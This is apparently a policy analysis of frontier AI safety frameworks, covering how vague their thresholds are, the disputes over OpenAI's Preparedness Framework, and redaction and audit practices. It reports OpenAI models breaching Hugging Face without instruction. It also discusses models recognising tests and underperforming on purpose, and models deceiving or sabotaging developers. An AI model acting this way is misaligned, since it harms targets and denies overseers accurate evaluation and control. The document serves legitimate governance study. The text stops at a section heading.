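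The researchers also left out system cards, which contain most of the published test procedures. They did so because a framework is a lasting commitment, while a system card describes what a company did once, and because including the cards would have favoured companies that publish more documents. This choice affects the ranking. Meta ranked just above Google DeepMind, whereas AI Lab Watch, which considers a wider range of evidence, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent.

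A good score may not reflect good practice. xAI had committed to sharing evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card. The scoring criteria mostly check whether a company has a process, not whether the process works, so a company can earn credit for a threshold far too high to catch a dangerous model.

Two more researchers checked all the scores for consistency, but some are still debatable. The study reports that no company sets a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a success rate below 1 per cent for jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals), and it gives xAI zero for this. This finding is hard to reconcile with xAI's 2025 rule that a model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions. Readers can challenge such a score because the researchers published their reasons.

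### How much risk is acceptable?

A risk tolerance is the most risk a company is willing to accept. The researchers give the example of a less than 1 per cent chance per year of causing more than $500 million in damage. Meta scored highest for defining its risk tolerance, at 22 per cent, followed by OpenAI at 16 and xAI at 13. The other nine companies all scored below 10.

The scoring method explains much of this result. Four-fifths of the score is for the tolerance itself, split equally among a description in words, a probability for each scenario, and a fully numerical version. The remaining fifth is for how the company arrived at its tolerance, for instance by consulting regulators. A company with a perfect description in words and nothing else would get only 27 per cent, so the finding mostly means that companies don't publish probabilities.

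Meta scored 75 per cent for its description. It lists the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent in each area, including widespread economic damage from fraud and scams. An outsider could use that list to choose which scenarios to study, but not to decide whether a release is acceptable, because Meta gives no maximum probability for any of the outcomes.

Capability thresholds were a little better, but no company scored above 25 per cent for putting numbers on them. One of OpenAI's thresholds for AI that improves itself is among the most numerical. A model reaches it by producing a generational improvement, such as the one from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months. To apply this threshold, an outsider would need OpenAI's start and end dates for the 2024 improvement, a way to tell a generation from a smaller update,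 and a number for "several".

### Wording that leaves the decision open

The study gives "may consider" and "as appropriate" as typical phrases companies use when writing about pausing development. Other phrases in the table come from particular frameworks, and the last column shows wording Tarnwell could use instead.

| Wording | What an outsider can't predict | What Tarnwell could write |
|---|---|---|
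| "may consider" | Whether the company will do anything, since doing nothing also complies | "We will stop training within two days" |
| "as appropriate" | Which cases call for action, and who decides | "Whenever a model gets into 10 of the 20 networks" |
| "if deemed necessary" (Google DeepMind, on updating its case that a model is safe) | What evidence would lead to a change | "After any confirmed attack that used our model" |
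| "on a reasonable cadence" (Anthropic, on reviewing safeguards) | How often reviews happen | "Every three months" |
| "material uplift" (Amazon, on its thresholds) | How much help to an attacker is too much | "If the success rate of novices doubles" |
| "appropriate governance function" (Google DeepMind) | Who makes the decision | "The head of testing" |

"May consider" is much more damaging than "on a reasonable cadence". Under "on a reasonable cadence", somebody will eventually review the safeguards, and the outsider only lacks a date. Under "may consider", a company could comply whether it discussed a pause briefly or not at all.

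A single provision can also contain several vague terms. In its August 2025 framework, xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were "material and unjustifiable". To predict a shutdown, an outsider would have to guess which risks xAI considers material, what could justify them, and whether xAI would act even if both conditions were met.

Promises about when to test show that companies can be more exact. Anthropic scored 100 per cent on this measure. Its 2025 policy called for a full assessment once a model had four times the effective compute of the last one tested, or after six months of improvements from fine-tuning and similar methods. (Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with gains in how efficiently developers use it.) Naver promised to test every three months, or sooner if performance rose sixfold. Seven of the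 twelve companies scored 10 per cent or less because they had no regular schedule, though a company can set one without any advance in measurement. An outsider applying Anthropic's rule would know which compute figures to ask for but would still need to get them from the company.

### What OpenAI's framework obliges anyone to do

A second study looks much more closely at a single framework, the one OpenAI published in April 2025. In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) used a method from affordance theory, which began in psychology and studies what objects allow people to do. They labelled clauses in the framework by how strongly each one pushes someone towards or away from an action. The labels are allow, encourage, discourage, request, demand and refuse, and only demands and refusals are impossible to work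 around. They applied the labels to three parties: OpenAI's leadership (the chief executive or a delegate), its internal Safety Advisory Group, and the board's safety committee.

They found no demands. They label the clause letting OpenAI's leadership approve or reject the advisory group's recommendations as allowing rejection, and the clause letting the board reverse a decision "where necessary" as a request. Their tables contain one refusal, the only wording they considered impossible to work around. It protects the chief executive's freedom to act by preventing the advisory group from blocking a decision by leadership.

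This helps to interpret the scores in the larger study. Its researchers gave OpenAI 90 per cent for having the advisory group but only 50 per cent for the group's ability to challenge management, because leadership can make decisions without it. The first score can be high even if leadership ignores the group, because it measures only whether the group exists.

Coggins and colleagues' broader claim, that the framework guarantees no risk reduction of any kind, is less convincing. They argue partly that the framework is "materially nothing more than a PDF file", but that would be equally true of a framework with exact thresholds and named decision-makers, so it doesn't help distinguish a vague framework from a specific one.

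OpenAI's framework requires the company to have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before it deploys a system with "High" capability. The word "sufficiently" weakens this requirement, because the advisory group decides what it means and leadership can overrule the group.

Their finding that the framework encourages OpenAI to release models with "Medium" capabilities for severe harm has a similar problem. OpenAI had removed the terms "low" and "medium" because those levels played no part in how it ran the process. The framework therefore allows OpenAI to release such a model without extra safeguards, but "encourages" seems too strong.

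Coggins and colleagues also compared the framework with the MIT AI Risk Repository, which sorts more than 1,600 risks from the literature into 24 categories. They found that OpenAI prioritised testing in only three categories. The framework was never meant to cover many of the others, such as unfair discrimination and environmental harm, and Coggins and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI tests for some of them separately.

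Their third finding is that the chief executive can release even more dangerous models, especially if competitors do so first. The framework does let OpenAI relax its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. But OpenAI must rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Outsiders could at least check for the announcement, so this is one of the easier clauses to hold OpenAI to.

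### Are the newer versions more specific?

Two companies rewrote their frameworks while the researchers were scoring all twelve, and both new versions are vaguer in places. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework had a threshold for AI that substantially speeds up AI research, with a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example. Version 3.0 refers only to "historical rates". An estimate of 1.8 times the 2020–2024 rate could have been placed just below the old example, but version 3.0 gives no figure to compare it with. Google DeepMind also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function", the phrase in the table above. Although it is less precise in these places, version 3.0 covers an additional risk, harmful manipulation.

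xAI's February 2025 version had committed the company to notifying law enforcement "immediately" in certain cases and to having outside teams test its safeguards. By August, xAI "may notify" law enforcement, and the commitment to outside testing was gone. The researchers point out that a company can simplify its public text while tightening what it does internally. Neither company published reasons for the changes they list, so outsiders couldn't tell whether that had happened.

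In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy that the researchers had scored. In the new version, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally if it lacked adequate safeguards, and explained the change at length. xAI removed the two numerical limits from its framework in June 2026, and OpenAI announced a rewrite of its own framework in August.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers some of these changes. Its reviewers graded companies on evidence available by 3 June 2026. The table compares the companies' grades for safety frameworks with those in the previous edition, the *AI Safety Index* (2025).

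| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C |
| Meta | D+ | C- |
| xAI | D+ | D |

These grades are a rough guide to specificity because they also cover safeguards and governance, and each reviewer decides how to weight these factors. They also aren't fully independent of the larger study, because the Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence.

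The index's recommendations are more informative than its grades. It recommends that Anthropic replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones, and that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta make theirs measurable. According to the index, it is unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the executives. The index also finds no procedure at xAI that links a crossed threshold to a release decision.

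The index also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement in place. That is a serious concern, but weakening a pledge doesn't necessarily make it vaguer. If Tarnwell raised its limit from 10 networks to 15, outsiders could apply the new rule just as well as the old one.

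Some frameworks have become more specific and others less. Meta's has improved most clearly, with more detail on how it identifies risks and builds threat models. Anthropic's is still comparatively detailed and includes commitments to third-party audits, but it gives outsiders less information for predicting when the company would stop. Google DeepMind's now covers misalignment and internal use of its models as well as manipulation, but it lacks measurable thresholds for them. xAI has become harder to predict. Its D grade doesn't yet reflect its removal of two numbers, because the new version took effect four weeks after the reviewers' cutoff for evidence.

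## What happened when outsiders applied OpenAI's framework themselves?

In 2026, outsiders twice applied OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework to decide what it required the company to do, and both times they disagreed with OpenAI. Grading a framework's text doesn't show whether people who apply it reach the developer's verdict, but cases like these do. The two cases also show which parts of the text people argue about. They can't show how often outsiders disagree with OpenAI, since journalists rarely report that a watchdog agreed with a company.

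### GPT-5.3-Codex and the safeguards against misalignment

On 5 February, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as "High" in cybersecurity. The critics accepted the classification but disagreed with OpenAI about what followed from it.

For a model at that level, OpenAI's framework lists security controls, safeguards against misuse, work on cyberdefence, and "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for large-scale internal deployment. The misalignment safeguards are meant to protect against the model working against its developers, for instance by deceiving them or sabotaging their research, while the company's staff are using it. Large-scale internal deployment is the only condition the list attaches to these safeguards.

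The column beside the list describes the risks. According to one sentence there, which begins "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability," models that can get past OpenAI's monitoring could compromise the company's ability to track all other risks. A model has long-range autonomy if it can carry out a long series of actions, such as those needed for a cyberattack, without human direction.

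The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had released the model without the misalignment safeguards its framework required. OpenAI replied that the extra safeguards apply only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, and that the model had not shown such autonomy (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). In the system card, OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous", said it had only recently noticed the problem, and promised to clarify the wording in future versions.

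OpenAI acknowledged that its monitoring of internal use, which checked the model's work afterward, would not have been adequate for a safeguards report on internal deployment. The two sides therefore mainly disagreed about whether the framework required such safeguards for this model.

| Part of the framework | Case for "always required" | Case for "only with long-range autonomy" |
|---|---|---|
| List of safeguards for High cyber capability | The misalignment safeguards have no autonomy condition | The list only makes sense together with the risks beside it |
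| Sentence beginning "In conjunction with" | It gives a reason for the safeguards but doesn't limit them | It describes the one risk in that row that comes from the model itself |
| Entry that defines long-range autonomy | It requires a "misalignment" safeguards report for any model that is High in any tracked category | OpenAI's note in the system card doesn't mention this entry |

OpenAI's reading is more reasonable than its critics acknowledged. The framework doesn't list misalignment safeguards for models that are High in biology or in self-improvement. OpenAI presumably added them to the cybersecurity row because the risk described there involves long-range autonomy.

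But the entry in the last row is hard to fit with this reading, because it requires a report whether or not the model is autonomous. The framework also lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" first among the claims that OpenAI might make about its safeguards against a misaligned model. OpenAI could therefore have written the report, argued in it that GPT-5.3-Codex couldn't act alone for long enough to do serious damage, and let its Safety Advisory Group assess the evidence. On balance, the text supports the Midas Project's position, more clearly on the report than on the safeguards themselves.

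Nathan Calvin, general counsel at the advocacy group Encode, wrote of the supposed ambiguity that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, gives the Midas Project's side and reports that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, reached the same conclusion. All of these people regularly criticise AI companies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the same verdict from readers with no stake. AI Lab Watch read the framework in 2025, before any model was in dispute, and praised it for prominently including risks from misalignment during internal deployment, but that praise didn't address the role of autonomy.

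### Was the model autonomous?

Outsiders who accept OpenAI's reading still have to find out whether the model has long-range autonomy. OpenAI had no robust test for this and no threshold. It relied on proxies such as TerminalBench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, and on its own experts' judgement.

The system card contains evidence for both sides. GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of 15 simulated attacks on computer networks, compared with eight for its predecessor, and OpenAI wrote that its performance suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tests AI models, found that the model was still making progress on difficult tasks after tens of hours. But the model solved none of the challenges that the security company Irregular set it in planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks. In some of Irregular's other tests, it asked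 for hints or gave up, contrary to its instructions.

The definitions also overlap. A model that reaches "High" by automating whole cyber operations nearly meets the definition of long-range autonomy, which also includes tricking people when an attack depends on it. OpenAI had written that it couldn't rule out this kind of automation, so an outsider could reasonably infer that it couldn't rule out long-range autonomy either.

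OpenAI thus applied opposite standards of proof to cybersecurity and autonomy. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity without definitive evidence, but as lacking autonomy because its tests and experts had not found any. If it had been as cautious about autonomy as it was about cybersecurity, the misalignment safeguards would have applied even under its own reading of the framework. The framework has no rule for which standard to use, so an outsider couldn't have predicted the choice.

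The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified the wording before the release either way. This seems right whichever reading is correct, because a note published with the model comes too late for anyone who has already applied the framework. OpenAI told Nolan that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws", including SB 53, a California law that requires large developers to follow their published frameworks. The state Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. Gallagher points out that no independent body exists to settle such a dispute before a model's release.

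### Had the models that breached Hugging Face reached "Critical"?

"Critical" is the higher of the two cybersecurity thresholds. A model reaches it if it can develop, without human intervention, "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" in many hardened, real-world critical systems. (A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about.) A model also reaches it if it can devise and carry out a novel attack strategy against hardened targets, given only a general goal. OpenAI then has to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security standards that are good enough for a Critical model.

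Two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, took part in the Hugging Face breach of July 2026. Nolan (2026) reports in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* that several outside experts thought the Critical threshold seemed to have been met. Calvin said the unreleased model looked "awfully like" it met the criteria. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thought a plain reading would lead to the same conclusion. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if this wasn't Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

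Johnston also saw how OpenAI could disagree. It was unclear whether the exploits in the breach satisfied "of all severity levels", which might require a more severe kind of exploit that gives an attacker control of a computer's operating system.

Suppose testers give a model ten hardened critical systems and, without human help, it develops working zero-day exploits in four of them. Three exploits give it full control of the machine, and one reveals only minor information. Whether the model counts as Critical depends on how testers read "all severity levels" and "many." "All severity levels" could mean that the exploits must include the most severe kind, which these do, or that they must cover every level from minor to severe, which these don't. "Many" could mean at least three systems, or more than half. The model is Critical only under the first reading of both terms. Oddly, a model that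 found only severe flaws would fail the requirement to cover every level.

The route through a novel strategy might suit the breach better because it doesn't mention severity or "many". OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* confirms that nobody had instructed the agents to target Hugging Face. But outsiders would still have to decide whether the strategy was "novel" and the targets were "hardened", and the framework doesn't define either word.

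When Nolan asked whether the models were Critical, OpenAI replied only that it was reviewing the incident. On 7 August, OpenAI said it had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as High. It later called Astra the first model it had designated as Critical, which implies that it had not given the unreleased model from the breach that designation. OpenAI did not explain in any of its four statements about Astra which part of the definition the unreleased model failed to meet.

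The breach also reopened the February dispute. Johnston argued that a model that had operated independently for days clearly had long-range autonomy, so the misalignment safeguards should have applied even on OpenAI's reading. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that the company had not monitored every training run and test in which models used tools. Whether this broke the framework depends partly on whether a test counts as "large-scale internal deployment", another undefined term.

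### How OpenAI reached its verdict on Astra

Astra took no part in the breach, according to OpenAI. The company's verdict on it changed over four weeks.

| Date (2026) | OpenAI's verdict on Astra | What OpenAI reported doing |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Can't rule out Critical | Pausing Astra work that didn't meet new security requirements |
| 18 August | May be Critical, on preliminary evidence | A two-week pause in some training of its latest models; its largest planned run still on hold |
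| 1 September | Critical | Restarting a large training run on 28 August; judging Astra's safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | Critical | Releasing the model |

Outsiders could easily miss the difference between a model that may meet a risk threshold and one that does. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI had determined that Astra presented a Critical risk, while OpenAI's own statement that day still said Astra "may meet" the threshold. Fortune described the pause as the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety.

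"Halt further development" is one of the clearest instructions in the framework, but outsiders would still have struggled to predict what OpenAI did. It continued smaller-scale training under stricter controls, and it restarted the large training run for future versions of Astra four days before announcing that Astra was Critical. This was consistent with the framework if OpenAI had by then specified what safeguards a Critical model needs. The April 2025 version contains no such standard. In it, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but its 1 September announcement still linked to that version.

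According to the announcement, the safeguards must robustly prevent malicious users from developing zero-day exploits for hardened critical systems, and must rapidly detect and contain harmful actions by the model itself. The announcement also reports that, in tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden requests for help with cyberattacks, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. These results show that the safeguards improved, but the announcement gives no pass mark, so readers can't tell whether 91.5 per cent was enough.

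### A looser summary of the same threshold

OpenAI also described the Critical threshold in plainer language on 1 September, and its *Safety overview* (2026) repeated that description almost unchanged two days later. The table compares the plainer description with the framework.

| 2025 framework | September summary | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" | finding unknown flaws and ways to exploit them | No condition on severity |
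| "many hardened real-world critical systems" | "many well-protected systems" | The systems need not be critical ones |
| "without human intervention" | "without a person guiding each step" | A person could step in occasionally |
| Or a novel attack strategy, from only a general goal | Not mentioned | One of the two routes is missing |

A team working from the summary could call a model Critical when a team working from the framework would not. Under the summary, the main doubt about the July breach would be whether OpenAI and Hugging Face together count as "many" systems. OpenAI probably didn't mean to change the rule, since any short summary loses detail and OpenAI also gave both original conditions almost word for word in the 1 September announcement.

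OpenAI had also paraphrased the lower threshold, "High", loosely. *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) describes "High" models as able to develop working zero-day exploits against well-defended systems, or to "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions. The exploit clause is close to the September summary of "Critical", except for the number of systems and whether a person guides the model. The assistance clause is much weaker than the framework, which requires a model to remove bottlenecks and gives examples of automation. AI Lab Watch had found the framework's own High threshold "pretty vague" and its Critical threshold "extremely high", but the two thresholds are much closer together in OpenAI's paraphrases.

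The published evidence that Astra can exploit severe flaws is fairly strong. It got a perfect score on a benchmark of known flaws. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed severe flaws. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol. In expert-led assessments, Astra broke out of a hardened browser to run commands on the computer, and gained full control of a hardened operating system. This is close to the kind of exploit Johnston thought the threshold might require.

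The evidence is weaker on the other terms. OpenAI describes expert assessments of only one browser and one operating system, and few people would call that "many". It doesn't say which of the two routes Astra qualified by, or how much the experts guided the model. An outsider might well agree that Astra was Critical, but would have to trust OpenAI's judgement to reach that verdict from the published results.

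### Four causes of disagreement

Unclear grammar started the February dispute, and it was the easiest problem for OpenAI to fix. If the safeguards list had included the words "only for models with long-range autonomy", and the entry defining long-range autonomy had matched, nobody could have claimed that the safeguards applied to every High model. But the two sides would then have argued about whether this model was autonomous. The opposite wording, "whether or not the model has long-range autonomy", would have settled the dispute, because both sides already treated the model as High.

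Undefined terms mattered most for the Critical threshold. Tarnwell could replace "many" and "of all severity levels" with "full control of at least three of the five systems on our list", and "without human intervention" with "no human input after the first instruction". These definitions are somewhat arbitrary, since a model that controlled two systems might be almost as dangerous, but they would let two people who saw the same results reach the same verdict.

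**Missing tests** are harder to deal with. OpenAI couldn't publish a pass mark for long-range autonomy because it didn't have a robust test for it. It could have published an interim rule, such as assuming that a High model was autonomous until a good test showed otherwise. The Safety Advisory Group would then have had less to decide, and outsiders would have known the answer in February without running any tests.

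Outsiders lacked evidence that even a perfectly drafted framework would not have given them. In July, Calvin, Johnston and Wildeford were judging an incident from OpenAI's disclosures and press reports. They couldn't inspect the exploits or check how much the models had done alone, and doing so might have changed their verdict. OpenAI had much better access to the facts, so it was in the best position to explain why the unreleased model wasn't Critical.

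### Has the rewrite settled either dispute?

Constantin reported that when OpenAI announced the rewrite on 18 August, it thought the Preparedness Framework, mostly dating from 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building. Six weeks later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out early guidelines for structured safety arguments during training and said the company was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, describes the company's safeguards from training to deployment. As of early December, ten months after promising to clear up the February ambiguity, OpenAI appears not to have published a new version of the Preparedness Framework.

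OpenAI could have clarified the text earlier, when it published its Frontier Governance Framework in May. It repeated the Critical definition almost word for word and added examples such as "self-directed campaign orchestration", but didn't explain "all severity levels" or include a rule for when High cyber capability requires safeguards against misalignment. In the accompanying announcement, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, so the unclear text remained in force.

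OpenAI has changed its practice more than the text of its framework. Since August it has required monitoring for misaligned behaviour whenever models of "Sol capability or higher" undergo any reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or evaluation that involves tools. This rule doesn't depend on long-range autonomy, so the February question now matters less for OpenAI's strongest models. An outsider applying the new rule to another model would need to know how OpenAI measures "Sol capability".

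## Which details cannot safely be published, and can restricted access take their place?

OpenAI could define "many" and "all severity levels" without helping attackers. Most other gaps in published frameworks could also be filled safely, for example by naming the person who decides or giving the date of the next review. But a description complete enough for an outsider to repeat every test would also include material that developers have good reason to keep private.

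### Information that would help someone build a weapon

A useful threat model identifies the steps where attackers get stuck. For a biological weapon, attackers could use a precise account of those steps to learn what to work on, even without AI.

In its 2025 policy, Anthropic dealt with this by keeping a private list. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold" for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but kept a list of capabilities that would lead it to strengthen its safeguards. It shared the list only with selected organisations, such as the AI Safety Institute and the Frontier Model Forum, which could in principle check whether Anthropic's tests covered everything on it. Others knew the list existed, but if they found a model doing something alarming, they couldn't tell whether Anthropic had promised to act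 on it.

The practice doesn't seem to have continued in that form. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July, doesn't mention the list, though Anthropic may still keep one internally. The closest equivalent is a plan to address models that could help develop new kinds of chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic will identify the most worrying ways this could happen, write recommendations for detecting and responding to them early, and share this material with policymakers. That should help governments prepare, but they wouldn't necessarily learn from it which capabilities would make Anthropic change its safeguards.

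The danger justifies withholding only some of the details. For those new weapons, the same policy describes a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes, which would otherwise need to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. It compares the team with one that has only the AI models of 2023, and considers harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. These details help a test designer decide what kind of people to recruit and what to compare them with, without explaining how to make a weapon. Meta similarly publishes its threat scenarios but withholds the breakdown of how someone could carry them out, according to the Future of Life Institute.

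### Test questions that models might train on

If a test's questions and answers are online, a developer may train its next model on them, even by accident. Suppose a model can solve 30 per cent of the questions on a test without having seen the answers, but has memorised the answers to 40 per cent of them. It will get those right and solve 30 per cent of the rest, for a score of 58 per cent.

A model that has memorised the answers to a hacking test looks more dangerous than it is, which could lead to unnecessary safeguards. On a test of honesty or refusals, memorised answers make it look safer than it is. Developers therefore have a stronger case for keeping honesty and refusal questions private, and outsiders have more reason to want someone other than the developer to hold them.

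A developer can publish the method and keep the questions private. Tarnwell could publish its instructions for building practice networks, three sample networks and the scoring script, and keep the 20 live networks private until it retires them. Outsiders could then build 20 networks of their own. If the model got into 11 of Tarnwell's networks but only four of theirs, they would know that the instructions or one of the sets was flawed. MLCommons, an industry group, uses a related approach for its AILuminate safety benchmark. It runs the test privately and has reserve sets of prompts it can swap in, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

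An outside evaluator that owns the test questions doesn't want the developer to see them, and the developer doesn't want the evaluator to have the model. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing arrangements protect this privacy poorly, especially the evaluator's, and explores cryptography and special hardware that could let the two run a test without revealing the questions or the model.

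The demonstrations so far have been modest. MINT Research describes one from 2024 by OpenMined, with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. It used GPT-2, then five years old, in place of a frontier model, and five rows from another dataset in place of the confidential biosecurity test. A collaboration that used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite published its method but no score. Three Google DeepMind researchers wrote that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts", which would remove the risk of training on them. Even if this works perfectly, it only guarantees that a particular model took a particular test, so the public would still have to trust that the evaluator wrote good questions.

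Evaluators can keep a test's questions secret and still publish its threshold. A US executive order of June 2026 set up classified tests of AI models' hacking ability, with a classified threshold. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch errors. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, which already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI companies for money.

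### Details that would help people defeat safeguards

On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) describes its planned security controls only at a high level, to avoid compromising its defences. The controls include traps for intruders, such as fake model weights. Knowing that these traps exist might make thieves more cautious, which does little harm, but knowing which files are fake would let them avoid the traps.

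This kind of secrecy is easier to justify for the AI filters that screen a model's answers than for cryptographic systems. Cryptographers generally hold that a good system should remain secure even if the attacker knows everything about it except the key. The filters have no key, and an attacker with a copy of one could try a million wordings until one got through, without the company noticing.

A better reply is that outsiders need to know how well a safeguard works more than they need to know its design. Tarnwell could report that 50 testers spent 2,000 hours attacking its filter and found three ways through, two of which it has since closed. Outsiders can also attack a safeguard without seeing its design, as in bug bounties, where companies pay people for finding flaws. OpenAI wants outside assessors to go further, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin,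 2026). They would get "grey box" access, which generally means some knowledge of the internal workings, and would test whether safeguards survive jailbreaks.

### Trade secrets

Commercial secrecy can hide much of the evidence behind a risk assessment. METR investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research and was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". This is partly a safety argument, since faster progress by a careless competitor could be dangerous. The redactions also protect Anthropic's lead, and readers can't tell which motive mattered more.

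Companies can publish most of a framework without revealing valuable secrets. Those secrets are mainly about how a company builds models, and a competitor learns almost nothing about that from a detail such as "10 of 20 networks, ten attempts each".

Research speed is harder to separate from trade secrets, because the evidence includes how much computing power the company uses and how quickly its models improve. Outsiders can check what a finished model can do without learning how the company works, which is a reason to base thresholds on that where possible. Tarnwell could also promise to lift its commercial redactions after 18 months, because training methods that could be very valuable to a competitor when new are probably out of date after two years.

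### Models that recognise a test

O'Brien reports in *Evaluation Awareness* that leading models can already distinguish tests from real use with high reliability, and that some reason about how to respond. A model that recognizes a test might do badly on purpose to seem less capable, or behave better than it otherwise would. Publishing a test in full could make this worse, because later models may train on the description and learn to recognize the test.

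But secrecy is a weak defence here. Even a model that has never read about Tarnwell's practice networks can notice that no employee ever logs in and that every pump has the same serial number. Another team that followed Tarnwell's instructions exactly would build equally unconvincing networks, get the same low score and confirm the wrong conclusion.

Outsiders need other evidence, such as the model's reasoning during the test, its internal workings, and records of its ordinary use. A developer can't publish all of this, because the records include customers' data and the reasoning may contain dangerous material. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model from outside is insufficient, partly because models can be aware that they are being tested. Apollo, which studies AI systems that covertly work against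 their developers, also argues that such tests couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Of all the reasons for withholding detail, test awareness makes the best case for giving outsiders access.

### Redactions with reasons

The simplest substitute for full publication is to tell readers where details have been withheld. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, covering its threat models, test results and safeguards. Its policy allows redactions for legal obligations, intellectual property, public safety, personal privacy and possibly other reasons. Anthropic must disclose every redaction and aims to explain each one briefly, though it warns that the explanations will often be very general.

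Suppose Tarnwell blacks out a paragraph between its test results and its conclusion that the model is safe, and labels the redaction "intellectual property". Readers know that the argument depends on something they can't see. They can ask why a judgement about water pumps involves a trade secret, but they can't check the answer. An independent body could check it for them, as STREAM allows for biology tests.

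Labels don't help if the public and private versions differ in how certain they sound. In the public version of its August 2026 report, Anthropic said that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, where Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". The difference matters because Anthropic's threshold for automated research is roughly a doubling of the pace of AI progress. Someone who read only the public sentence would have thought the company was surer than it was.

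### Compliance reviews

Homewood and colleagues expect compliance reviews to make companies follow their frameworks more closely and to reassure people inside and outside the company. The drawbacks are the risk of leaks, the cost, and damage to the company's reputation. They think companies can partly reduce these drawbacks by borrowing practices from other industries. They divide the design of a review into six questions and suggest a minimalist, a more ambitious and a comprehensive approach to each. The table gives invented minimalist and comprehensive answers for Tarnwell.

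| Question | A light review | A thorough review |
|---|---|---|
| Who does it? | An accountancy firm | Accountants and specialists in hacking tests |
| What do they see? | Tarnwell's final test report | Raw test records and internal messages, plus interviews |
| How do they judge? | Pass or fail for the whole framework | A separate finding, with reasons, for each promise |
| What does the public learn? | That a review took place | The full findings, with redactions marked |
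| What happens after a failure? | Managers receive a letter | Tarnwell can't release the model until it fixes the problem |
| When does it happen? | Once a year | Once a year and before each major release |

The thorough review would catch much more, but it would also expose confidential records to more people and could delay a release by weeks, so Tarnwell might reasonably choose a mixture. The easiest improvement is probably the one in the fourth row, since the findings already exist and publishing them has little downside except embarrassment.

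Anthropic published an internal review of this kind in October 2024. It found that one set of evaluations had finished three days late, which hardly mattered. More seriously, some evaluations had not used basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model, such as giving it several attempts and using the best one. Anthropic judged the risk to be low. Checking only dates and signatures would have revealed the delay but not the weak tests.

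Anthropic now promises to commission a third-party review about once a year. The review will cover "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a reviewer could confirm that Anthropic published a risk report on time without checking whether the report was right.

### Outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

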